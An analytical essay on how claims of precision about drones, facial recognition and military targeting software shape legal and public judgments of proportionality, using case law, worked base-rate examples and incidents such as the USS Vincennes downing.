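# How Claims of Algorithmic Precision Shape Legal and Public Judgments of Proportionality

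## Proportionality and what a claim of precision measures

Proportionality is a legal principle that limits how much harm a state may do in pursuit of a legitimate aim. Soldiers apply one version when they decide whether to attack a target with civilians nearby. Judges apply another when a government restricts a right, for instance when police scan the faces of people walking past a station. Both versions involve weighing a gain against a harm without a formula.

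Armies and police forces often defend their actions as precise. They make this claim about guided bombs, drones, facial recognition, predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them) and decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human who decides. A precision claim is any public statement, with or without a number, that a weapon, system or procedure hits or identifies what its operators intend. Courts, legislators and the public hear these claims while deciding whether some harm was acceptable. The main worry is that the claims make them look less closely at what happened.

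### The rule for attacks

In war, the proportionality rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). The United States and Israel never joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Widmar (2014) point out in *On Target* that both accept nearly all of its targeting provisions as customary law, meaning law that binds states through their own consistent practice. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who edited the ICRC's study of customary law, concluded that the proportionality rule applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

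The rule concerns expected harm. If a commander expects two civilian deaths, on good information, but the bomb sets off a hidden ammunition store that nobody could have known about and kills thirty people, those deaths do not make the attack unlawful. A commander who expects thirty deaths for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody dies. People who review a strike afterwards must therefore work out what the commander knew, and the death toll is only indirect evidence of that. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, academic and government experts, notes how difficult this becomes when the decision rested on classified intelligence. He reports a suggestion that armies keep records of their decisions and release them after some years so that outsiders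 could check them.

Proportionality is usually judged by the expectations of a "reasonable military commander". A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal proposed that standard in 2000. It accepted that commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories could disagree in close cases, but thought many would agree when the harm was clearly out of proportion. In 2003 the tribunal's judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of what he or she knew, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties.

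Military lawyers admit that this is a loose standard. The examples in military manuals are mostly obvious. An army may bomb an ammunition dump although a farmer is ploughing the field beside it, but it may not bombard a village because of a single sniper. For cases in between, Gisel reports that people with military expertise can react very differently to similar scenarios, and the experts at the 2016 meeting could not agree on whether the standard is objective or subjective. Criminal law leaves still more room, because the International Criminal Court's statute defines the war crime of disproportionate attack as requiring harm that is "clearly" excessive.

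A precision claim is part of the information a commander uses to judge proportionality. If his staff tell him that the bomb will land within a few metres of the aim point and that the software has identified the right house, he will expect less civilian harm and more military gain than he otherwise would. If they are wrong and he had no reason to doubt them, the attack may still be lawful. Its lawfulness therefore depends a good deal on whether it was reasonable to rely on the claim, which depends on who tested the weapon or the software and under what conditions.

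Proportionality is only part of what an attacker owes civilians. Article 57 contains a separate duty of precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive;
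- give effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Attackers must take this and other precautions even when the expected harm is proportionate, as Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. An attack on a command post might pass the proportionality test with three expected civilian deaths and still be unlawful because the attacker could easily have waited until the shop next door had closed.

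Article 50 adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. Britain's military manual refers to "substantial doubt", and American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used a standard of "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, but neither is defined as a percentage.

### The test for policing and surveillance

Where there is no armed conflict, human rights law and domestic law take over. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public authority may interfere with it only in accordance with the law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society, for purposes such as preventing crime. To decide what is necessary, British judges ask four questions. The judges in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case about facial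 recognition in Wales, went through them:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Taking all this together with the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

The rational connection test is easy to satisfy. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), a commentary on the Supreme Court decision behind the modern test, a government need only show that the measure logically furthers its goal. Judges are also limited in looking for a less intrusive measure, since they should not substitute their own view for the legislature's on exactly where to draw a line. That leaves much of the decision to the fair balance stage, where judges have to make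 a value judgment similar to a commander's.

The rights test includes the search for a less restrictive alternative, which the law of war places under the duty of precautions. The rights test can also cover a whole scheme, such as a police force's policy on facial recognition, while the law of war's proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time. A court examining a scheme can consider evidence of how it has performed over months of use, including how many people it wrongly flagged.

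A court may also decide a case without considering proportionality. A policy must first be "in accordance with the law", which requires rules that are public and clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) considered only this requirement in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a challenge to the London police's facial recognition policy, because the claimants had chosen not to argue proportionality. A ruling that a policy is clear enough is therefore not a finding that its benefits outweigh its harms, though it could easily be reported as one.

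American law on police stops uses a different test. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly, a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest. Schmitt and Schauss, summarizing work by the law professor Geoffrey Corn, describe a general pattern in which the government must have more information to justify a deeper intrusion. Reasonable suspicion concerns what the officer knew about the person at the time of the stop. It does not require anyone to consider whether the whole scheme justifies its burden on the thousands of people it never flags, or whether a gentler method would have worked. In its focus on the information available at the time, it is closer to the rule for attacks than to the European rights test.

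### What "precise" can mean

The word covers at least five different measurements.

Weapon accuracy is how close a munition lands to the point its operator aimed at. Identification accuracy is how often the people or objects selected as targets are correctly identified. The two are independent, so a missile can hit its aim point exactly even when the operator is aiming at a misidentified house.

For software that picks people out of a crowd or a database, two further numbers matter. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not be. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Machine-learning researchers call the second number "precision", which adds to the confusion because a police force that describes its system as precise may be quoting the false positive rate.

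The last measurement is the accuracy of the collateral damage estimate, which staff prepare before many strikes to forecast the civilian harm. How closely these estimates match the actual harm is separate from how accurately the bombs hit their aim points.

Schmitt and Schauss offer a way to see how several of these numbers fit together. In their framework an attack is disproportionate when

*the sum of (value of each civilian or civilian object × probability of harm to it)*

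is excessive relative to

*value of the military effect sought × probability of achieving it.*

The probability of achieving the effect is itself the product of three factors: the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the probability that the strike kills or damages it, and the degree to which this brings about the wider effect. They insist that this is a way of thinking, not a formula for mechanical calculation. Invented numbers still help to show what weapon accuracy can and cannot do.

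If an attacker is 60% sure that the man in a house is an insurgent commander, and the missile has a 95% chance of killing whoever is there, the chance of killing the commander is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. The chance of killing somebody else in his place is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. With a missile that kills 99% of the time, these figures rise to about 59% and 40%. Only better identification would make the mistaken killing less likely. Schmitt and Schauss make the general point that a person's vulnerability to the weapon is usually the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian. Weapon accuracy does reduce harm to people near the target, and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol accordingly lists it among the factors that determine the danger to civilians.

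Lawyers disagree about whether to discount civilian harm by its probability. Schmitt and Schauss think a 10% chance of a death should weigh less than a certain death. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, rejected this. They held that an attacker either reasonably expects the harm, in which case it counts in full, or the harm is speculative and does not count. If probabilities count, each improvement in claimed accuracy slightly reduces the expected harm. On the Tallinn majority's view, small improvements change nothing, but a strong enough claim could remove the harm from the assessment by making it speculative.

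The table matches each measurement to the part of each legal test that it bears on most directly.

| Measurement | Rule for attacks | Police and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon accuracy | Choice of weapon (precautions); expected harm to bystanders | Rarely relevant |
| Identification accuracy | Duty to verify the target; presumption of civilian status; likelihood of gaining the military advantage | Rational connection to the aim |
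| False positive rate | How many civilians a selection system exposes to mistaken attack | Fair balance: the burden on people of no interest to the police |
| Positive predictive value | Duty to verify: the chance that a particular recommendation is right | Reasonable suspicion for a particular stop; fair balance |
| Accuracy of the harm forecast | Expected civilian harm, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the forecast | Rarely relevant |

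None of the five indicates how important the aim is or how valuable a military target is, and none can determine when harm becomes excessive.

### A camera and 100,000 faces

Live facial recognition illustrates how different measures of accuracy can diverge. In the London system that Holgate and Farbey describe, cameras capture the faces of passers-by, and software converts each face into numerical values and compares them with those of people on a police watchlist. If the similarity reaches a pre-set score, the software alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide what to do. If there is no match, the system deletes the biometric data immediately.

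In a hypothetical deployment, a camera scans 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on a watchlist. The system flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 of the rest.

- Correct alerts: 90% of 20, which is 18.
- Wrong alerts: 99,980 divided by 6,000, which is about 17.
- Positive predictive value: 18 out of 35, or about 51%.

The system has raised no alert for 99.98% of the innocent people who walked past, but nearly half of its alerts are wrong. A police force could publicise the first figure and a campaign group the second, and both would be accurate.

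The reason is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Only 1 person in 5,000 here is wanted, so a tiny error rate among everyone else produces almost as many alerts as a high success rate among the wanted. With 200 wanted people in the same crowd, the same software would produce 180 correct alerts and about 17 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten would be right. With only 2 wanted people, about nine in ten of its alerts would be wrong.

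Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative. The camera classifies 99,981 of 100,000 faces correctly, or 99.98%. If the police flagged nobody, they would classify 99,980 correctly, which is also 99.98%.

The figures also depend on the pre-set score. If the police raise it, they get fewer wrong alerts but miss more of the people they are looking for. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the score, the watchlist and some idea of the crowd.

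The example passes the rational connection test, since the police found 18 of the 20 people they wanted. The accuracy figures don't show whether the police could have found them in a less intrusive way. To judge fair balance, a court would have to weigh the 18 against the 17 people wrongly flagged and the roughly 99,960 people the system scanned and cleared. It would also want to know why the police were looking for the 18, because finding violent offenders justifies more intrusion than finding people with unpaid fines. The 51% is the useful number for reasonable suspicion. American courts have not fixed a percentage, but an even chance that this is the right person is probably enough for a brief stop, at least until the officer has compared the faces.

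That comparison, which the example leaves out, may catch some of the 17 errors, but it does not always prevent a stop. In February 2024, police officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, after the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

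If the 35 alerts were instead a list of people to kill, 17 of them would be civilians. A precision of 51% might justify questioning someone in the street, but an attacker would still have a heavy duty to verify each name, and in most cases it is hard to see how he could attack on the alert alone. Even here the law sets no numerical threshold. Schmitt and Schauss hold that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, so 51% could conceivably be enough for a senior commander whose death would halt an offensive and far too little for an ordinary fighter.

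A precision claim can therefore be true and still leave most of the judgment of proportionality to be made. A judge or legislator who hears "99.98%" might weigh it with the other facts and ask for the base rate. They might instead let the number replace that weighing. Or they might judge the operator more strictly, because a force that can tell people apart so well has less excuse for harming the wrong ones.

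## The case for giving weight to precision

Many officials, engineers and ethicists believe that greater accuracy should make force or surveillance easier to justify. American officials argued this at length between 2010 and 2013, while the Obama administration was using drones to kill suspected members of al-Qaeda in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. Israeli officers, engineers at the software company Palantir and some military ethicists have since made similar arguments for software that helps soldiers choose targets.

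Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser and a former critic of targeted killings, recited the proportionality rule in a 2010 speech and said that American forces applied it rigorously (reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Koh's Legal Case for Drones*, 2010). He also said that the laws of war don't forbid pilotless aircraft or smart bombs, and that advanced technology had made American targeting more precise. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, later tied precision more closely to the law. In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (2012), he argued that drone strikes were proportionate because operators could adapt the weapon to spare people nearby. He said it was "hard to imagine a tool that can better minimize the risk to civilians".

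### The less accurate alternative

Brennan compared drones with heavier bombs, which can kill people far from the target, and with large deployments of troops. He also thought that a remote pilot, who is in no danger, might see more clearly whether civilians were present. Obama extended the comparison a year later in a speech, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy* (White House, 2013). He said that conventional aircraft and missiles were far less precise, that commando raids could start firefights with local people, and that invasions killed civilians in large numbers. Someone who condemns a drone strike for killing two civilians should therefore ask how many would have died if the government had pursued the same person by other means.

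The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends drones on more limited grounds. First Things' *Drone Use Is or at Least Can Be Moral* (2012) quotes him calling them morally preferable if they are more discriminate than the alternatives and the military action is justified. His "principle of unnecessary risk", which *Killing from a Safe Distance* sets out, does not depend on accuracy. It forbids a commander to expose his own people to lethal danger if a safer method would work as well, other things being equal. Strawser told the Guardian that the burden of argument should now fall on opponents of drones, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy*.

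In the law of war, comparing weapons is part of the duty of precautions. Suppose a commander can attack a house with a bomb that he expects to kill six civilians, or with a missile that he expects to kill one. The duty of precautions requires him to use the missile if it would achieve the same result. Proportionality also requires him to weigh the one expected death against the value of the target, and if the target is a minor courier, even the missile may be unlawful. Brennan's comparison with heavy bombs is a good reason to choose drones over bombs, but it does not show that any particular strike was proportionate.

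In some cases the government would not have attacked without drones. David Cortright, a scholar of peace and conflict, argues in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) that because drones reduce the costs and risks of using force, leaders will consider it where they otherwise could not. He cites the defence secretary Leon Panetta, who called drones the "only game in town" on the Afghanistan–Pakistan border. If Panetta was right, drones did not reduce civilian deaths there by replacing bombers, because the government would not have sent bombers.

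The same problem arises with surveillance. If officers would otherwise have stopped 200 innocent people who loosely fitted a description, most of those people avoid being stopped when police use the camera in the earlier example, which gave 17 wrong alerts. But if officers would have stopped nobody, the camera adds 17 wrong alerts and almost 100,000 scans of people the police had no reason to examine.

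Obama answered the objection by saying that doing nothing would invite far more civilian deaths, and that terrorists had, by any estimate, killed many more Muslims than drones had. But we can't use the number of people terrorists have killed to work out how many deaths the strikes prevented. Obama's evidence that they had prevented some included disrupted plots and a letter in which Osama bin Laden complained about air strikes. This is reasonable evidence that the strikes damaged al-Qaeda, but it doesn't give a number of lives saved to compare with the number of civilians killed.

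Commanders do sometimes hold their fire. Brennan said that American forces had called off strikes to protect civilians and returned another day. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, describes a similar choice in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town where insurgents were shooting at an American convoy. He believed that the law allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs on the buildings they were firing from, but he decided not to because of the risk to people nearby. A gunship better suited to the task arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

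Refusing to strike can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the same magazine that restrictive rules had made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died as a result. Nobody can answer that with confidence, but a fair comparison has to include those deaths.

### Expected harm and the forecast behind it

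Anything that truly lowers expected harm makes an attack easier to justify under the existing rule, so supporters of giving weight to precision do not need to ask courts for a special allowance for technology. Just Security, an online law journal, similarly argues that the law of war aims to minimise civilian casualties and does not require armies to eliminate them.

Palantir's engineers apply this reasoning to software. They demonstrated a tool that searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always uses the No Strike List, a global register of protected sites. Commanders can add other data and require several checks before a strike. Optional AI tools look for signs of civilians in photographs, videos and reports, and the targeting officer accepts or rejects each finding. In principle, an officer can learn about a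 shelter that would have taken too long to find by hand.

The Israeli army makes a similar claim about the software it used in Gaza, including a system called Lavender. It said in a statement reported by the NZ Herald that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate. Lawyers who defend Israeli practice add that the software is used only at the intelligence-gathering stage, that legal advisers and other specialists review proposed targets afterwards, and that a commander makes the final decision.

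All this depends on a sound forecast of harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of killing each person in the house next to the target. Staff believe two people live there, so they expect one death. If eight people are actually sheltering there, the expected number is four. A new weapon that halved the risk to each person would reduce it to two, still double the staff's forecast for the old weapon.

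Palantir's answer is to add fresher information, such as phone locations and social media posts. That would help if officers had time to consider it. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve armies' records but sees a tension between its speed and checking thoroughly who is near the target.

American officials gave the public little basis for judging their forecasts. Brennan said that the government approved a strike only with "a high degree of confidence" that it had the right person and that no civilians would die, except in the rarest circumstances. Obama raised the standard for avoiding civilian deaths to "near-certainty". Neither man gave a percentage, and Brennan declined to explain how the government identified people. Brennan had said in 2011 that drones had caused no civilian deaths for almost a year.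 He now acknowledged some but called them exceedingly rare. Obama conceded a wide gap between official counts and those of outside organisations.

Brennan's account also covered only part of the drone programme. Mother Jones' *What Obama's Counterterrorism Chief Won't Say About Drone Strikes* (2012) points out that he defended attacks on specific suspects but said nothing about "signature strikes", in which officials chose targets by their pattern of behaviour. The obvious danger in such strikes is misidentification, which his praise of the weapon does not address.

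### Errors that engineers can measure

Engineers can test a program on thousands of images whose correct answers they know and count its mistakes. They can then alter the program, test it again and update every copy. When an analyst misreads a photograph because he is tired or frightened, his commander may never learn why, and correcting one analyst does not improve the others' work.

Software can also attach a probability to each identification. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that this might make targeting more transparent and accurate. Analysts would still need to understand where the probability came from and corroborate it with other intelligence.

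The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the people whom the software rates as 80% likely to be militants are in fact militants. Checking this is easy in a laboratory, but after an air strike it may require identifying bodies under a collapsed building in territory that the attacker does not control. Brennan said that American agencies assessed the results of their strikes, including any civilian deaths. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, lists a lack of such assessments among the concerns raised about Israel's targeting software.

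Tests before deployment can mislead too. *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how Congress's auditors found that the US Navy had tested its Aegis air-defence system under conditions that let crews work out roughly when and from which direction a mock attack would come. The tests therefore gave little evidence of how the system and its crew would perform in a confused battle.

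Armies may also leave a known error in place. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

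Defenders can fairly reply that engineers could find the cause of the Patriot error and that a patch would have removed it. Ding himself wants better software development, with soldiers involved from the start, and he argues that this approach reduced risks when the US Air Force used it for planning software during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. His evidence is a good reason to trust an error rate measured in conditions like those of actual use, and to give much less weight to an official's assurance that a system is accurate.

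### The USS *Vincennes*

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, warn that people can trust machines too little as well as too much. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. This account is partly right.

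On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. A sailor checking the flight's transponder left his equipment set to the area of the airfield, where it probably picked up a military code from another plane on the ground, and he reported an F-14 fighter. Other sailors then told the captain, William Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

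Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed that the plane climbed throughout and was at almost 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. It had transmitted only a civilian code. One sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the height of the falling plane 33 seconds after the missile struck it. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone.

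This strongly supports the defenders, because the recordings let investigators establish, almost second by second, that the machine's data were right and the crew's reports were wrong.

But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It supplied an altitude, a speed and a transponder code, and the crew had to judge from these what the aircraft was.

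It also presented that information badly. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and no display indicated whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Without one, sailors in battle had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper. The computer may also have confused them by changing the airliner's track number and giving the old number to an American jet that was descending to land on a carrier. On this account, when Rogers asked about the old number, his crew correctly told him that the aircraft was descending.

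Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it would have settled the question, given the other signs of danger and the few minutes available.

A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had a less advanced radar, but its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that the plane was an airliner. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, he did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information than he did. The reputation of Aegis thus discouraged the one warning that might have stopped the attack.

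Trusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* reports that the first 30 days of fighting included 41,000 aircraft sorties but only nine missile attacks that Patriots might have countered. Because real threats were so rare, even a low false alarm rate would endanger many friendly aircraft.

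On the *Vincennes*, the machine's data were a reason not to fire, whereas software such as Lavender recommends people as targets. A commander who ignores accurate evidence that a plane is civilian kills its passengers, while one who ignores a correct recommendation to attack loses a military opportunity. That loss can lead to deaths later, as Deptula says of Mullah Omar, but the law treats the two mistakes differently because of the presumption of civilian status.

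Defenders of decision aids can point to more recent evidence that soldiers are too sceptical. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. The researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Some of that reluctance may have been a mistake, but a soldier who demands more proof before a strike that could kill many civilians is also following the duty of precautions.

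## The case that precision claims weaken scrutiny

The case for giving weight to precision depends on somebody checking whether the claims are true. Some scholars of law, international politics and technology think that the claims themselves make people less likely to check. Scrutiny here means ordinary acts, such as an officer asking for a second source before a strike, a journalist visiting the ruins, a judge asking for an error rate, or a parliament opening an inquiry. These scholars describe several ways that talk of precision could discourage such acts. Good evidence about how armies work supports some of these, but others rest mostly on conjecture about how people react.

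### Hitting the wrong person accurately

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), argues that American officials treat a weapon's accuracy as if it showed they had chosen the right target. She borrows part of her title from Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. When Cold War engineers called a missile accurate, they meant it would land near a military installation whose location they already knew. In counterterrorism the hard part is deciding whether a man without a uniform is a fighter, and a better guidance system doesn't help with that.

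Brennan's 2012 speech is one of her examples. He began with weapon accuracy, citing the drone's ability to hit a military objective precisely. He then moved to identification accuracy, suggesting that no earlier weapon had let Americans "distinguish more effectively between an al-Qa'ida terrorist and innocent civilians". Brennan could reply that a drone improves both, because its operators can watch a house for hours before they fire.

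Suchman sets Brennan's statement beside the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 52 of them, or 1.6%, as high-profile targets. Another 534 were civilians and 190 were children, together about 22%. The remaining 2,565 are listed only as "other". These figures do not show that Brennan was wrong about civilians, since many of the "other" may have been ordinary fighters. But outsiders cannot confirm that the identifications were accurate if they cannot tell whether three-quarters of the dead were fighters or civilians.

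Behaviour is a much less reliable sign than a uniform that someone is a combatant. Suchman quotes a manager at the arms company Northrop Grumman, who proposed in a presentation that where friends and enemies look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". In practice, analysts have to rely on the actions a camera can record, which are mostly movements. A farmer who drives out at night to water his fields may move much as an insurgent does.

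In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan. The geographer Derek Gregory, whose work Suchman draws on, found that people in a large, noisy network misread what they saw while trying to establish "positive identification" of a threat to troops on the ground. Lauren Wilcox, a security scholar, concluded that sharper pictures will not correct a mistake if viewers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous.

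In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) describes his service with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. The procedures for finding insurgents reinforced what the unit already believed, and it concentrated on raids at a time when working with local people was arguably more useful. His account is one member's direct observation of one unit. It shows how a targeting process can reinforce the assumptions of the people using it, but not how outsiders judged the raids.

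Even weapon accuracy is a narrower idea than it sounds. Engineers usually report it as circular error probable, which they find by launching several bombs at a target and measuring the radius of the circle that contains the closest half. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research website at Utrecht University, objects that the other half land outside the circle. That is true but a little unfair, because about 94% of the bombs land within twice the radius if the misses follow the standard bell-shaped pattern. The size of the explosion may matter more. The same website quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou as saying that a Hellfire missile kills everyone within 15 metres and wounds everyone within 20.

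Military professionals know this. In 2000 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined precision to include finding, discerning and tracking targets, as well as assessing the results. Any confusion between the two kinds of accuracy probably arises when officials shorten the idea for the public.

### Turning a judgment into a number

In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, the Utrecht law scholar Dorsey (2025) uses the term "quantification logics" for the habit of translating legal and ethical judgments into numerical or statistical models. Dorsey traces this habit back to the Vietnam War, when American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score how far they had pacified the countryside, using measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked objective but depended on subjective reports, and some people manipulated the data.

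Her first worry is that planners will ignore whatever they cannot count. Dorsey notes that the models armies use to forecast civilian harm often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects. Intimacies of Remote Warfare cites an estimate that as many as 100,000 people died indirectly after the bombing of water purification and electricity plants in the 1991 Gulf War. Even an accurate forecast of deaths at the points of impact would have missed almost all of these.

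Dorsey is also concerned about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. Suppose software estimates two civilian deaths, and three hours later an analyst reports that several cars full of people have arrived. A commander who saw the estimate might raise it to four, while one who never saw it might say ten. Dorsey thinks casualty cut-offs, the numbers of expected deaths above which a strike needs higher approval, have a similar effect, because officers come to think of anything below the limit as acceptable. She acknowledges that armies did not design the cut-offs to settle what is lawful. Their purpose was to send difficult decisions to senior officers, which is a form of scrutiny.

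The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) summarises work by the lawyer Taylor Woodcock, who concluded that decision-support systems could not make the contextual judgments that proportionality requires. Software has improved much since 2023, so critics should be careful about relying on what it cannot do. They have a stronger argument when they say that the law holds the commander responsible. A commander who only read a figure off a screen cannot explain why he thought the harm acceptable.

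There is little direct evidence that commanders reason less when they have numbers. One of Dorsey's examples of lost skill is a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI. The experiments on Israeli military personnel found the opposite problem, that participants were reluctant to follow the software.

### Skipping the precautions

Dorsey regards proportionality as a last safeguard, to be applied to the harm that remains after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. She argues that targeting procedures built around numbers have made proportionality the central test and drawn attention away from precautions.

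Suppose fighters keep rockets on the ground floor of a building, four families live upstairs, and software forecasts five civilian deaths. An officer who starts with proportionality asks whether five deaths are excessive for that many rockets. He may reasonably decide that they are not, and approve the strike. A second officer, who starts with precautions, asks when the families go out, whether a smaller bomb would do, and whether there is time to warn them. He might find a way to destroy the rockets without killing anyone. If that was possible, the first officer's strike was unlawful even though his answer on proportionality was right. A more accurate forecast would not have helped the first officer, and might have made him more confident that he had done his duty.

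Citing her work with Marta Bo, Dorsey describes the result as "manufacturing space for proactive justifications" of civilian harm, meaning that staff prepare a justification for the deaths before anyone has tried hard enough to prevent them. *Deciding with AI Systems*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, makes a similar complaint that people increasingly use the law of war to justify destruction, while developers market targeting software as accurate.

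Speed makes the problem worse because precautions usually take time. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as a legal excuse.

It is harder to show that claims of accuracy cause the weaker scrutiny. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, base their case study on the reported use of such systems by the Israeli army since 7 October 2023. Such reports can indicate that officers skipped checks, but they cannot establish that the officers would have checked more if nobody had told them the software was accurate. The army was also fighting a new and much larger war and accepted higher levels of civilian harm, either of which could explain hurried decisions.

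### Calling every death an accident

Zehfuss (2018), a scholar of international politics, argues more broadly in *War and the Politics of Ethics* that the West's commitment to fighting ethically has enabled and enhanced violence instead of constraining it. Precision bombing is one of her main cases.

Zehfuss's earlier article on targeting, which Intimacies of Remote Warfare quotes, discusses how officials express regret for civilian deaths and call them mistakes or accidents. She replies that anyone who chooses to bomb has accepted that innocent people may die, and that such deaths are a "structural possibility" of bombing that can happen even when everything goes to plan.

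To illustrate her point with invented numbers, suppose each strike in a campaign has a 2% chance of killing a bystander. Planners can truthfully describe each such death as unlikely. Over 1,000 strikes, though, they should expect about 20 that kill bystanders, and can be almost certain of at least one. An official who investigates those strikes one at a time will see each as bad luck. He would have to look at the whole campaign to see that the planners could have predicted the total and decided whether to accept it.

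Officials sometimes claim that precision rules out civilian deaths, rather than just making them unlikely. When Britain was about to join the bombing of the Islamic State group, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said the Brimstone missile was so precise that it "eliminates civilian casualties". A family that reports a death after such a statement is contradicting a minister. Officials who believe him will look for another explanation, perhaps that the dead man was a fighter or that somebody else's bomb killed him. The family must then find fragments, photographs and witnesses, although the military has the video of the strike and the record of the missile's path.

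That last step, from the language of accidents to a burden on the victims, is an inference. Testing it requires following complaints through an army's procedures, as journalists have done for people killed by coalition air strikes in Iraq but left out of the official figures.

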